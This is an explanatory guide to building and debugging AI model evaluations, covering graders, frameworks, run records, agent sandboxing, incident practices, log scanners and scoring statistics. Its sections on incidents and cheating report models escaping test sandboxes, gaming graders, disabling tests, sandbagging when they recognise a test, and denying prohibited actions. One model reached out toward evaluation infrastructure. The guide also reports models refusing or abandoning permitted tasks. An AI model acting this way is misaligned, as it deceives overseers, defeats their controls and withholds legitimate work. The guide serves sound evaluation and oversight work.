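The steps described in the first section suggest dividing the code into modules for data, prompts, the connection to the model, the grader and the calculation of the overall score, although the Network doesn't list the modules itself. With this division, an evaluator can test a second model by changing only the connection.

Separating the grader from the code that sends the questions saves the most trouble. Suppose a single script sends each question, searches the response for a letter and stores only a 1 or a 0. If the search rule turns out to be faulty, the evaluator has to pay for the whole run again. The new responses will also differ somewhat from the old ones, so the evaluator can't tell how much of the change in the score came from the rule. Verma could measure the exact effect of his three rules because he applied them all to the same saved responses.

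*LLM-IDEA* (2026), a paper about an agent that designs scientific experiments, describes an automatic check that the scoring code never loads the software for calling a language model. This prevents anyone from adding an LLM judge to the scoring by accident.

The Network's advice on code lists established software practices but, surprisingly, does not mention automated tests. A test runs part of the program on an input for which the programmer knows the right output. For the train question, tests can check that the grader accepts "B", "Answer: B" and "(B) 60 km/h", and that it rejects an empty response and one that considers B before settling on C.

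The evaluator can also test the whole program with fake models. A fake model that always returns the key should score 100%, one that returns nothing should score 0%, and one that always answers B should score the share of questions whose key is B. These tests take a few minutes to write and cost almost nothing to run. A warning about empty responses would also have caught the faulty RedSage-Bench run.

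*LogDx-CI* (2026), a benchmark of tools that shorten error logs for a model to diagnose, has 165 tests of its own code, covering both single functions and complete runs. Each release includes a file of hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the contents of the prompts, graders and test cases. If someone edits one of these files without updating its hash, an automatic check fails. This prevents a small improvement to a prompt from entering the benchmark under its old version number.

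However, tests can only show that the code does what the programmer intended. If the programmer writes a loose search rule, believing that the last equals sign marks the answer, the tests will pass when the rule finds that sign, even if the answer is elsewhere.

The documentation should explain what the evaluation measures, how its code is structured and what its known limitations are. For the science benchmark, the limitations might include that all the questions are in English, 12 share a passage and two experts dispute three of the answers. Anyone who wants to use the benchmark for another purpose can then see what to check first.

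### Evaluation frameworks and the Engineering Playbook

Few evaluators need to write all this code themselves. An evaluation framework is a library with code for sending questions to models, handling errors, grading answers and saving logs. The Network names Inspect, which AISI released as free software in 2024, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Inspect also supports tools, multi-turn conversations and grading by a second model. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

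The Network recommends frameworks because they reduce the mistakes people make when writing everything from scratch. For example, when a provider rejects a request, a hastily written script might store an empty response and mark it wrong. *HEPToolBench 1.2* had to replace four rejected requests to one model with new ones made under the same settings. The benchmark has only 31 tasks, so if each counts equally, four rejected requests marked wrong could lower a model's score by up to 13 points.

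Evaluators who use a framework still have choices to make. The four libraries that Epoch AI compared present the same questions with different prompts and temperatures, so "we used a standard framework" doesn't fully describe a run. A fault in a popular framework also affects everyone who uses it. Evaluators should record the framework's version and still read some of the model's responses.

AISI reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, stopped using its own framework after trying Inspect for three months. Apollo said that some of Inspect's features, such as secure environments for agents, would have taken it months to build. METR has also built its evaluation platform on Inspect. These examples come from AISI, which develops Inspect, and don't measure how many errors the framework prevents, but they suggest that specialists find it less work to share this software than to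 maintain their own.

A framework still needs computers to run on and a way to control access to models. On 18 June 2026, AISI released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the infrastructure it has built over two years of testing advanced models. The Playbook has five layers:

- Evaluate covers the testing framework.
- Isolate covers how to contain a test, with stronger containment for riskier work.
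- Connect covers the link between researchers and model providers, where an organisation can control costs and keep a record of requests.
- Run covers the researcher's working environment, including data and computing power.
- Scale covers how to host the largest downloadable models on supercomputers.

AISI wrote the Playbook for researchers running a first evaluation and for organisations setting up a testing platform. Users can adopt the layers separately. The furniture shop would need the first two and perhaps some cost control from the third, but could ignore the guidance on supercomputers. AISI plans to keep updating the Playbook, so an evaluator who follows it should note the date.

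### From five questions to the full run

The Network advises evaluators to alternate between small runs to find bugs and larger ones to confirm that everything works, and to begin the full run only when they are confident in the setup. The earlier division of the science benchmark into 5 questions for exploration, 45 for tuning and 150 for the final score fits this advice.

The evaluator should read the full log for the first 5 questions. The log should contain the exact text the model received, the complete response, the answer the grader extracted and the grade. The evaluator should check that the template inserted all four options and that no response stops mid-sentence.

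Five questions are too few to reveal occasional faults. A fault that independently affects one response in ten has a 59% chance of not appearing in the first five, but less than a 1% chance of not appearing in 45. The evaluator can therefore use the second stage to count how many responses have no recognisable answer, reach the length limit or end in an error. The score should also be plausible. If a model that does well on similar tests scores near 25%, the level expected from guessing, the evaluator has reason to stop and investigate. A score a few points below expectations means little with so few questions.

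The evaluator can also use the second stage to estimate the cost of the full run. If 45 responses cost $4.50, five trials on each of the 150 remaining questions will cost about $75, plus the cost of any LLM judge. After fixing a fault, the evaluator should go back to the 5 questions, because the fix can introduce another.

Before the full run, the evaluator saves the code and stops changing it. A spending limit is useful as long as the evaluator records which runs it stopped. *LLM-IDEA* set a limit that halted runs automatically, and four of the 130 runs in one group reached it. If evaluators counted such runs as ordinary failures, the score would partly measure the budget.

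A run of 150 questions with five trials each should produce 750 responses and 750 grades. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for evaluations that use LLM judges, saves the item counts so that users can compare them with the number of graded rows. A mismatch indicates that the run was interrupted or filtered.

### What to record about a run

An average score alone isn't enough to check a result or explain why a later run differs. The Network wants evaluators to keep the full logs and the details needed to interpret them. The table shows what a record for the science benchmark might contain.

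| Field | Sample entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version | 1.0.1, with a list of the 150 items | Someone compares scores from different questions or answer keys |
| Model version | Model A, release of 3 November 2026 | The name "Model A" later refers to a newer model |
| Provider | The developer's own service | Another group uses a provider that runs the model at lower precision |
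| Date and time | 12 November 2026, 09:10 to 11:45 UTC | Nobody can connect an odd result to an outage or update |
| Code commit | 7f3a91c, with framework and library versions | Another group runs code that handles the data or answers differently |
| Prompt templates | Full text and hash | A change in the instructions looks like a change in the model |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, high reasoning effort, limit of 8,000 tokens, five trials | A later version of the software uses different defaults |
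| Grader version | Model J, release of 1 September 2026, with rubric 3 | A stricter judge makes the model look weaker |
| Purpose | Final run, after tuning runs 14 to 22 | Someone reports the best tuning score as the result |
| Item counts | 150 items, 750 responses, 750 grades | An incomplete run passes for a complete one |
| Task log | Everything the model received, wrote and did | Nobody can regrade the responses or see why an item failed |
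| Judge log | Everything the judge received and wrote | Nobody can tell whether the model or the judge made the mistake |

A code commit is a saved state of the code, identified by a hash. It does not include uncommitted edits, so evaluators should commit all their edits before starting the full run. It may also leave out the libraries that the code uses, and a change in one of these caused the reordered rows that Batzner and colleagues found.

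If an evaluator records only the settings they changed, a later change to the defaults can make it unclear which values the run used. *JudgeArena* avoids this by saving the value of each key setting used in the run, including defaults, along with the exact command that started it. The evaluator also needs to save the full text of each prompt with its hash, because a hash can show that two prompts differ but not how.

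Keeping full records of an evaluation can take a lot of storage. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, produced 43 gigabytes of logs and saved computer states. Its public files omit these but include a row of data for each run, the code the agents delivered and a list linking each main claim to the command that reproduces it. The full logs of a multiple-choice test are far smaller, so there is little reason to discard any. Whether to publish logs is a separate decision, because they can contain private data or test answers.

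### Why the same settings may not give the same result

With this record and the saved responses, another group can recalculate the score, but it may not be able to get the same responses from a model that runs on a company's servers. Responses vary even at temperature zero, and providers can change the software, numerical precision or maximum input length behind a service. Eventually they withdraw old models.

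A seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, helps reproduce only the parts of a run the evaluator controls, such as the order of the questions. *LLM-IDEA* also stores the identifier the provider gives each request. The identifier could help the provider investigate a strange response if the provider still has its own records, but it doesn't recreate the conditions of the original run.

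Downloading a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, gives the evaluator much more control. The downloaded model won't change or disappear, and the evaluator can keep using the same inference engine. But most of the strongest models can't be downloaded, and the shop would be testing a different service from the one it plans to buy.

Running models at about the same time often gives a better comparison than reusing old results. Suppose the shop tested its current model in March and wants to compare it with a new one in December. If it reruns the current model in December on the same messages, it won't mistake a change in the provider's service or in its own software for a difference between the models. The March record can still show whether the current model's results have changed since then.

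### Isolating agents

An agent that runs commands during a test can delete files, send messages or make purchases, while a model that only answers multiple-choice questions can do little harm. The Network therefore describes sandboxing agents in containers or virtual machines, which are isolated environments that keep them from affecting the rest of the system. A container packages a program with the files it needs but shares the core of the host computer's operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system and usually provides stronger separation.

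Sandboxing also makes an evaluation easier to move to another computer, since the environment moves with it. Starting each attempt in a fresh copy of the environment prevents it from finding files that another attempt left behind. The evaluator should record the sandbox's configuration, because memory limits affected the scores in Anthropic's experiment.

The Network leaves the details of sandbox design to other publications. At minimum, the shop's sandbox would have a copy of the order database with invented customers and no connection to the real payment system.

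### The October 2026 practices for incidents

Even the leading developers have failed to keep their models isolated during testing. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed in summer 2026 that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred.

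In October, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The document uses "super intelligence" (SI), the US government's preferred term for AI. The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

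| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence. 6. Limit and stop unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Check and improve containment before restarting agents. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

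The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator set. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to such an incident. If the shop mistakenly connects its test to the real payment system and the agent pays a refund as instructed, the shop is at fault and this isn't a control incident. If the agent gets around a restriction to reach the payment system on its own, that probably is a control incident.

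Much of the advice on preparation applies established cybersecurity practice to agents. Organisations should give an agent only the access its task requires, limit its network connections to an approved list where possible, and be able to stop it quickly. They should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, so an environment that safely contained an older model may not contain a newer one.

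Some of these controls also affect the score. The agencies recommend telling agents clearly what the task covers and what they must not do. These instructions become part of the prompt and may change how a model behaves, so evaluators should give every model the same instructions and save them with the other prompts. Restricting network access may also make a test less realistic, but this is usually worth accepting for a highly capable agent.

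The practices were partly a reaction to the summer's events, but NIST had already brought together more than 400 people for a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The future work it describes includes updating NIST's general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents, monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing information.

Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models being tested. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies relied almost entirely on AI for this because the tests produced so much data. The shop has only a few thousand conversations, so its staff can read a useful share of them.

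## Debugging an evaluation

A low average score can mean that the model couldn't do the task or that the grader didn't recognise its answers, so evaluators have to look for the cause. When they find a fault, the Network wants them to document it, decide whether to rerun the affected part and record what they changed.

### A low score caused by the grader

Suppose the evaluator of the science benchmark tries two models on the 45 tuning questions. Model A gets 27 right (60%). Model B, which beats A on most published tests, gets only 18 right (40%).

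A gap of 20 points on 45 questions is near the limit of what chance could plausibly produce, so the evaluator looks for other evidence in the logs and finds that the grader extracted no answer from 13 of B's responses, compared with one of A's.

The evaluator then reads all 27 of B's failed responses, along with ten that passed, and sorts the failures by type. In 14 of them, B chose the wrong option. In another ten, it chose the right option but the grader recorded no answer. The other three stop mid-sentence.

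After sorting the failures, the evaluator still has to explain them. The ten unrecognised answers all have the letter in bold, which puts asterisks around it in the raw text. The grader only recognises a letter that comes straight after the colon. To test whether the asterisks are the problem, the evaluator removes them from one response and grades it again. The response now passes, so the asterisks were the cause.

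The evaluator changes the rule to ignore formatting marks and adds one of the ten responses to the automated tests. The evaluator doesn't need to run the models again, but should regrade both models' saved responses. Both models now have 28 right answers, because one of A's answers was also in bold, so the 20-point gap came entirely from the grader.

B's three unfinished responses need another run with a higher length limit. Rerunning only those three would take little compute but could inflate the score. Suppose a model finishes half its attempts at a hard question within the limit and gets 80% of them right. Without the limit, it would also finish the longer half and get 40% of those right, for an overall success rate of 60%. If the evaluator replaces only the unfinished attempts, the new attempts succeed 60% of the time, so the measured rate is $0.5 \times 80 + 0.5 \times 60$, or 70%.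 It is safer to rerun all the questions for both models under the new limit.

Finally, the evaluator records the old and new scores, the reason for each change, and the new version number, then returns to the five exploratory questions.

Real graders produce gaps as large as the one in the invented example. Berriche and colleagues found that a cybersecurity model scored 0.3% on one task when its response had to match the key exactly, and 80.0% when it only had to begin with the key. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that one model answering questions about Indian financial regulation had 101 failures under strict scoring. Only 8 remained after a second model reviewed most of them, and the first model's rank reversed.

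Smaller errors are harder to notice. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compared a pattern-matching rule with human graders on MMLU. Llama-3.3-70B scored 84% under the rule and 89% under human grading. The rule also ranked Gemma-3-27B above Qwen-3-32B, the reverse of their order under human grading.

An answer-extraction rule that works on one benchmark can fail on another. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a pattern-matching rule found no answer in 0.1% of Apertus 70B's responses to the harder part of ARC, but in 21.2% of its responses to GPQA. For the smaller Apertus 8B, the GPQA figure was only 4.9%, so the rule would have penalised the larger model much more on that benchmark.

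### Signs, checks and remedies

The table lists the main faults. One sign can have several causes, so the check matters more than the sign.

| Fault | Sign | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting or parsing error | Many responses with no extracted answer | Compare the extracted answers with the full responses | Correct the rule and regrade every model |
| Refusal | Apologies, few tool calls, the same message over and over | Search for refusal phrases, then read some transcripts without them | Revise the prompt or obtain access without safeguards, and report any refusals that remain |
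| Broken item or environment | No model succeeds, or stronger models do worse than weaker ones | Try to solve the item with the same information and tools | Repair or drop the item for every model |
| Truncated output | Responses that stop mid-sentence, or token counts bunched at the limit | Look up why each response ended | Raise the limit and rerun |
| Unintended shortcut | Success in very few steps, or on hard items but not easy ones | Compare the transcript with the intended solution | Close the loophole and rerun |
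| Degraded serving | Scores or response lengths that differ between providers | Run the same items on the developer's own service | Correct the configuration or change provider, then rerun |
| Recognition of the test | Words such as "test" or "scenario" in the model's reasoning | Remove the cues and see whether behaviour changes | Make the setting more realistic and report how often recognition occurs |

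Refusals can affect a large part of a result. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a study of 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 cybersecurity tasks. The researchers read a sample of failed attempts and then measured the length of every transcript. About 30% of one model's transcripts ran to around 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were variants of an apology and a refusal. The model usually submitted these refusals through the answer tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A search limited to short transcripts would have missed them.

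Three other models stopped some tasks after a first attempt and instead declared the task impossible, gave the user instructions or asked for help. UK AISI calls these soft refusals. They are hard to find with a keyword search because they contain no explicit refusal.

The Network knows of no robust way to prevent unintended refusals. If a model refuses 30 of 100 tasks and solves 40 of the other 70, its success rate is 40% overall and 57% on the tasks it attempted. The second figure doesn't necessarily measure its ability either, since the refused tasks may have been harder than the others. An evaluator who can't remove the refusals should report both figures.

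Faults in an evaluation's environment or scoring can make a model look less capable than it is. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite researchers who installed missing software packages in a cybersecurity evaluation and improved performance by 10%. The paper also cites two scoring faults in the benchmarks HCAST and CORE-Bench that led evaluators to underestimate Claude models by 16% and 17%.

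The hardest fault on the list to rule out is that the model recognises it is being tested. A model may behave more cautiously, or deliberately do worse, if something in the input suggests an evaluation. The cue can be as small as a word in a file path. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages displayed a path containing the word "benchmark", which the developers noticed only later. An evaluator can search the model's reasoning for references to testing, but the Network warns that a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it.

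Removing the cues and rerunning the same items is a more direct check. If behaviour changes, the cues mattered. If it doesn't, the model may still have recognised the test from something else, such as an implausibly tidy task. How to measure recognition that the model doesn't express is an open research question.

### CAISI's search for cheating

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI published a study of cheating in the centre's past agent evaluations. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. CAISI's *Background* to the study explains that the definition depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. Such a shortcut counts as cheating even if no rule prohibited it.

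The study distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds information that improperly reveals the answer, for example on a website or in a file left in the test environment. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task. A programming agent might disable a test that its code fails, or write code that works only for the tested values.

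CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it built a scanner, a program that searches transcripts for a particular behaviour (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). A group of language models reviewed each transcript using a rubric of known cheating risks for that benchmark, examples of what does and doesn't count, the original score, and information about the intended solution. Each model gave a confidence score from 1 to 10 and listed the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI kept the cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every successful case that CAISI reported.

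| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Transcripts in which cheating led to success |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (software vulnerabilities) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These percentages are lower bounds, because the scanner may have missed cases. They are also averages over several models, which can hide a larger effect on one model. On SWE-bench, CAISI found grader gaming in five of the 498 tasks that o4-mini attempted, which accounts for one percentage point of its score. It found none by the other four models. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same few tasks, so repairing those tasks would remove much of the problem.

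CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the centre now runs coding evaluations without internet access. In cybersecurity evaluations, agents can install software packages and visit approved sites, because the transcripts showed that agents also used the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation.

CAISI also rewrote its instructions. Some had been too loose, such as those for Cybench, which didn't prohibit models from looking up solutions. A CVE-Bench rule against looking up any additional information was too strict, since human researchers would normally download the program's source code. The new prompts put the rules in labelled blocks, separate from hints. This also reduced the scanner's false alarms because the reviewers had clearer rules to apply.

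Clear rules may reveal to the agent that its task is a test, a drawback the study doesn't discuss. One new rule strongly hints at this by warning that the attempt will be "judged a failure" if the agent uses the wrong method. An evaluator who wants to give clear rules without this hint could state the same limit as an employer would, for example by telling the agent which systems it has permission to access.

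CAISI advises evaluators to enforce the rules of an evaluation, because models that ignore them may otherwise score higher. Evaluators can find and discard the offending attempts by hand if violations are rare, or add a check to the grader that fails them automatically if violations are common. Discarding an attempt affects the score differently from failing it, so evaluators should choose between them before they know which model the choice would favour.

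Later evidence suggests that attempts to cheat are common. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, found that every model it checked tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. CAISI's low percentages are compatible with these findings because they count only successful cheating, by older models and on other tasks. CAISI also found that attempts were much more common than successes.

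UK AISI asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited. The models did not consistently admit it, and they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either, so evaluators need to examine the models' actions.

Checking that a task can be solved is partly a safety measure. In one of UK AISI's cases, a misconfigured task was impossible to solve. The model kept looking for other ways to succeed, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert but caused no damage.

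*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) searched transcripts from 15 agent benchmarks for similar problems and confirmed them in 0% to 67.0% of transcripts, depending on the group. Some groups consisted of transcripts already considered suspicious, so the high figures don't show how common the problems are across a whole benchmark.

### Seven steps for analysing logs

CAISI contributed its experience to a joint paper with UK AISI and several other organisations, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a procedure for analysing logs and illustrates it with a Cybench evaluation that ran 40 tasks ten times each and produced unexpectedly low scores.

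1. Define the purpose. In the example, the researchers wanted to know whether they could trust the result.
2. Prepare a database of the logs. They removed incomplete runs and put scores and other details into a standard format.
3. Explore the logs by hand and then automatically. Several agents had declined key steps as too dangerous or had stopped halfway.
4. Refine the question. "Why did the agent fail?" became a question about refusals, with a list of phrases and behaviours to look for.
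5. Develop a scanner. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed clear refusals in other words, so they had a language model sort transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.
6. Validate the scanner against human labels.
7. Use the results, for example to rerun the refused tasks or to analyse which tasks lead to refusals.

Dubois and colleagues warn against rushing the third step. They suggest reading transcripts of different lengths, from both passes and failures, and from tasks on which the same model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. For agents, they also suggest reading attempts that came close to a limit and successes that took suspiciously few steps. For some transcripts, it can be enough to read the start and end, or a few messages on either side of an error.

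The furniture shop could do this with a spreadsheet. Its staff might read thirty conversations, notice that a model often asks for an order number the customer has already given, and then count how often this happens in the remaining conversations.

### What Kirgis and colleagues found in τ-bench

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles that overlap with these steps. Evaluators should decide what kind of claim they are checking, confirm that the logs contain the information they need, check their labels against human judgments, and measure how the labelled behaviour relates to success. For example, if nearly all attempts to cheat occur in runs that failed anyway, cheating has hardly inflated the score.

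The researchers applied the principles to 13 models on τ-bench-Airline, the airline customer service test that the shop considered earlier. They first looked for tasks that agents almost never completed and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse. Two language models then reviewed the failures, and the researchers checked every task by hand.

Half of the 50 tasks had faults. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's written policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. Averaged over the models, the share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% on the full set to 40.0% on the 25 tasks without these faults.

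These two averages imply that agents completed a removed task in all five attempts only about 1.6% of the time ($2 \times 20.8 - 40.0$). Removing tasks that nearly every agent fails raises the average whether or not the tasks are faulty. The evidence that these tasks were faulty is the specific fault found in each one. A team at Amazon had also checked the benchmark, and 20 of the 24 tasks it flagged were among these 25.

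The transcripts also showed differences that the scores did not. On 13 valid tasks, the simulated customer pushed the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo broke it about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar scores. For a shop about to let a model issue refunds, that difference could easily matter more than a few points of accuracy.

### Validating a scanner

A scanner that uses a language model can make the same kinds of error as an LLM judge. To measure these errors, evaluators have people label a sample of transcripts without seeing the scanner's output, then compare the labels with that output. Precision is the share of the scanner's hits that are real, and recall is the share of real cases it finds. The F1 score combines the two and equals 1 when both are perfect.

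In the τ-bench study, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty, including 23 of the 25 on the human list (recall 0.92, precision 0.66). Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33 (recall 0.96, precision 0.73). Either model's flags would help an evaluator decide which tasks to read first, but automatically deleting every task GPT-5 flagged would remove 12 sound tasks and leave only 15 in total.

Dubois and colleagues did much better with their refusal scanner, which reached an F1 of 0.998 for detecting refusals and assigned the right one of four labels 99.0% of the time. However, refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and a single researcher supplied the labels. The researchers also widened the definition of an indirect refusal after seeing the validation results, then tested the revised scanner on the same validation set. This second test is less convincing than one on new transcripts, for the same reason that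 evaluators shouldn't tune a prompt on the final questions. Kirgis and colleagues recommend validating on transcripts that weren't used to write the rubric.

The sample should include transcripts from every category the scanner uses. It should also include transcripts the scanner did not flag, because without them nobody can estimate how many cases it missed. Rare behaviour usually has to be over-represented in the sample, which makes the scanner's precision look better than it will be in use.

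Suppose a scanner catches 95% of cheating and wrongly flags 2% of honest transcripts. On a sample of 100 cheating and 100 honest transcripts, it flags 95 and 2, so its precision is 98%. Among 10,000 transcripts of which 1% involve cheating, it flags 95 real cases and 198 honest transcripts. Its precision is only 32%, although the scanner hasn't changed. People need to check the transcripts it flags before anyone discards a result.

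Missed cases are harder to count. If people read 100 random transcripts that the scanner passed and find no cheating, the true rate among such transcripts could still be about 3%, which would mean about 300 missed cases in 10,000 transcripts. CAISI therefore found it useful to start with "overzealous" reviewers that flagged, for example, any internet search, and to remove the false alarms afterwards. UK AISI tested its cheating monitor on examples of cheating that people had already identified. This measures how often the monitor misses cheating that people can find, but not how often it misses cheating that people also miss.

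Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that scanners only shift the problem of unreliable grading to the scanners themselves, and that the money might be better spent on more test items. They reply that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is easier than carrying out a long task, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs. The second claim depends on whether the evaluation still has faults. More runs won't fix a faulty answer key, but once such faults are fixed, the money may well be better spent on more items.

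### Checking a provider with five questions

A provider can weaken a model by running it at lower numerical precision, using faulty software or formatting the conversation incorrectly. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a report on Epoch AI's work, also lists empty responses, settings that never reach the model and length limits lower than advertised. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference in τ-bench scores between its own interface and a standard one. Newly released models tend to have more of these problems than established ones, so their early results deserve particular suspicion.

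The Network recommends checking that results on the exploratory set are broadly consistent with published scores, in order to catch degraded serving. But that set has only two to five items. At a success rate of 60%, the standard error for five items is about 22 percentage points.

Suppose a fault cuts a model's success rate from 60% to 37%, a drop as large as the one MiniMax reported. On a five-question test, the model would still have about a 27% chance of getting at least three questions right, which would look normal. A 10-point drop would be almost impossible to detect. Five questions are enough to find out that a provider returns empty text, but too few to confirm a score.

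The simplest fix is to use more questions. An evaluator needs about 190 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in score from 60% to 50%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. A public benchmark of about that size, such as GPQA-Diamond, would also work if someone has published a score together with the prompt and settings. If the evaluator's setup differs from the published one, a gap in scores may come from the prompt rather than the provider.

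Comparing two services directly is often better, because both receive the same questions and the questions' difficulty cancels out. The evaluator of the science benchmark could run each of the 45 tuning questions ten times on the chosen provider and ten times on the developer's own service. If the model typically gets a question right either 89% or 11% of the time, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 2 percentage points. At the earlier price of 10 cents per response, the 900 responses would cost $90.

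For models with downloadable weights, evaluators can also check whether a provider's responses match those expected from the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test for this, which also covers cases where the provider has lowered the model's precision. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for responses that would be unusually improbable for the advertised model. On 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

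API-TAIL is designed to ignore changes that a provider may legitimately make, such as adding a system prompt. Some of those changes could still lower a benchmark score, so an evaluator should compare scores as well as run API-TAIL.

### Debugging only surprising results

The loop at the start of this section began with a score that looked too low. If evaluators investigate only scores that look wrong, they will miss faults that produce the scores they expected.

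Suppose two models both answer 60% of questions correctly, but the grader marks a tenth of each model's correct answers wrong, so both score 54%. The evaluator expected the first model to do better, so they investigate its score and correct the grading errors by hand. The second model's score looks about right, so nobody checks it. The first model now leads by 6 points only because the evaluator didn't correct the same errors in the second model's score.

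Correcting the grader and regrading both models would remove this lead, but not the bias from reading only failures. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 10 of 200 answers and wrongly passes 10 others. The errors cancel, so the total score is right. An evaluator who reads only the failures will correct the 10 wrongly failed answers and leave the score 5 percentage points too high.

Published audits often check for only one kind of grading error. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 attempts that graders had marked as failures, and acknowledges that this sample provides no evidence about wrongly awarded passes. The rubric that Kirgis and colleagues gave their language models also stops at the first step if the attempt passed, so it couldn't have found the loophole Zhu and colleagues reported in the same benchmark, where empty responses can pass. The corrected 40.0%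 may still include such passes.

The fix is to decide what to check before seeing the scores, and to run the same checks on every model. The shop could take 30 passed and 30 failed conversations at random from each of its three candidates, remove the models' names and the grades, and have staff regrade all 180. If a tenth of a model's passes are wrong, a random sample of 30 passes has a 96% chance of including at least one wrong pass.

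Evaluators can investigate anything surprising, but each time they find a fault, they should check the other models' transcripts for it, apply the same fix to every model, and keep the scores from before and after the fix. They should also agree in advance when to stop, for example when a fresh random sample turns up no new kind of fault. Otherwise, they can easily stop as soon as the model they favour is ahead.

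## Combining attempts and stating uncertainty

After fixing the faults they can find, the evaluator has a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each item and a column for each trial. They still have to combine these results into a score and estimate how much of it could be due to chance.

### Rules for combining trials

Suppose the model tries the train question ten times and gets it right three times. The mean is 0.30, which estimates how often a single attempt succeeds. Two other common rules look at groups of k attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k is right, and pass^k is the chance that all of them are. If c of the n trials were right, and someone draws k of them at random without putting any back, then

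$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are 120 ways to choose three trials from ten. In 35 of them all three trials are wrong, so pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or about 0.71. In only one are all three right, so pass^3 is 1/120, or about 0.008.

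The formulas above give the right answer on average. Cubing the mean instead gives 0.027, more than three times the formula's result. This shortcut treats an estimate of the success rate as the true rate. For example, the square of the share of heads in two fair coin tosses averages 0.375, although the chance of two heads is 0.25.

A third option is majority voting, in which the evaluator grades only the answer reached in most attempts. The table applies all four rules to the train question and to two models that each score 60% on the 200 science questions. The first model always gets 100 questions right, has a 50% chance on each of another 40, and always gets the remaining 60 wrong. The second has a 60% chance on every question.

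| Rule | What it estimates | Train question, 3 of 10 right | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | How often one attempt succeeds | 0.30 | 60% | 60% |
| pass@3 | How often at least one of three succeeds | 0.71 | 67.5% | 93.6% |
| pass^3 | How often all three succeed | 0.008 | 52.5% | 21.6% |
| Majority of 3 | How often at least two of three succeed | 0.18 | 60% | 64.8% |

An evaluator who runs each question once can't tell these two models apart.

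Pass@k suits people who can recognise a right answer, such as a programmer with a good set of automatic tests. It also suits an evaluator worried about attackers, who may need only one success. Extra attempts help little when the user can't check the answers. Pass^k suits a task that an agent will repeat without supervision. A majority-vote score measures a system that votes, and voting helps only on questions where the model is usually right, so it makes the result worse on the train question.

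Because pass@k rises with k and pass^k falls, a score under either rule means little without the value of k. The Network says that the choice of rule affects what the evaluator measures and that evaluators should document it. It suggests using the mean to assess typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk.

### Accuracy on these questions and on questions like them

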